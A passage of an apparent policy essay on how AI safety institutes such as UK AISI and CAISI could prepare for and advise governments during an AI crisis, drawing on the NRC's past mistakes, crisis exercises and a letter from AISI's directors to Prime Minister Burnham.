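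The larger risk is that people get better at the exercises without getting better at handling a real crisis. Designers tend to choose problems that have an answer, which they already know, so a team could do well every quarter and still make the NRC's mistake. Including some false alarms and some cases where the evidence never becomes clear would reduce this risk. The institute could also ask someone who had not worked on the analysis to argue against it before the briefing, a role Stello filled only by chance. In its statement on the recent AI incidents, the NCSC called for "clear plans for responding when the unexpected happens". It is not yet known whether the work Narayan announced in October will include exercises.

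In an acute crisis, an institute would need a route to the people making the decision, and UK AISI has the better claim to having one. On 29 November it sent Prime Minister Burnham a letter signed by its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, and he quoted it to MPs the next day. The letter warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham also read out the directors' statement that they "remain highly uncertain" whether AI capabilities could outpace human control. His willingness to pass on their doubts along with their warning is a good sign for a crisis. However, the letter concerned a trend, and the directors did not have to recommend stopping anything immediately.

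Burnham is also setting up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It could give the institute a regular forum if its staff attend and the committee can meet at short notice. It is less clear whether CAISI would be consulted in an emergency. Transformer wrote that the centre would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the administration's voluntary standards for models, but this would not entitle it to be consulted.

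Being close to a leader can make it harder to contradict them. After a prime minister has told Parliament that an attack was AI-enabled, an adviser who finds evidence that it wasn't would feel awkward saying so. An institute could protect itself by keeping a dated record of its advice and publishing it after the crisis. The NRC's error is well understood today partly because its officials' conversations were taped and an outside commission could study the recordings.
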